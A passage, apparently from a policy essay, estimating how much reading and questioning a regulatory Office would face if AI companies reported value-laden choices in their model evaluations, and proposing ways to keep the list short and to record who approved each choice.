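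The taxonomy would add to the reporting load, at least at first. If it lists 40 choices and a company needs half a page for each, that makes 20 pages per model, about a tenth of a long system card. If twelve companies each released four models a year, the Office would receive 960 pages, which one person could read in 32 hours at two minutes a page. Questioning the choices would take much longer. At an hour for each of the 1,920 entries, it would occupy roughly one full-time official for a year.

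That seems manageable if the entries replace explanations now scattered through several documents. The workload would also fall sharply if companies reported only what had changed. If five of the 40 choices changed with each model, the Office would receive 240 new entries a year. The greater danger is that the list would grow, as England's indicators did, because almost any technical decision involves some value judgement, including the choice between a false-alarm rate of 5% and one of 0.1%. Companies could then fill a long form with standard phrases.

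The Office could limit the list to choices that might reverse a decision about a threshold or a release. The treatment of refusals would qualify, since it moves the invented model's score from 60% to 84%, but a choice that could move a score only from 60% to 61% would not. The Office could also require companies to name, in confidence if necessary, who approved each choice. That would add only a few words to each entry, and the Office would know whom to question if the choice proved to be a mistake.
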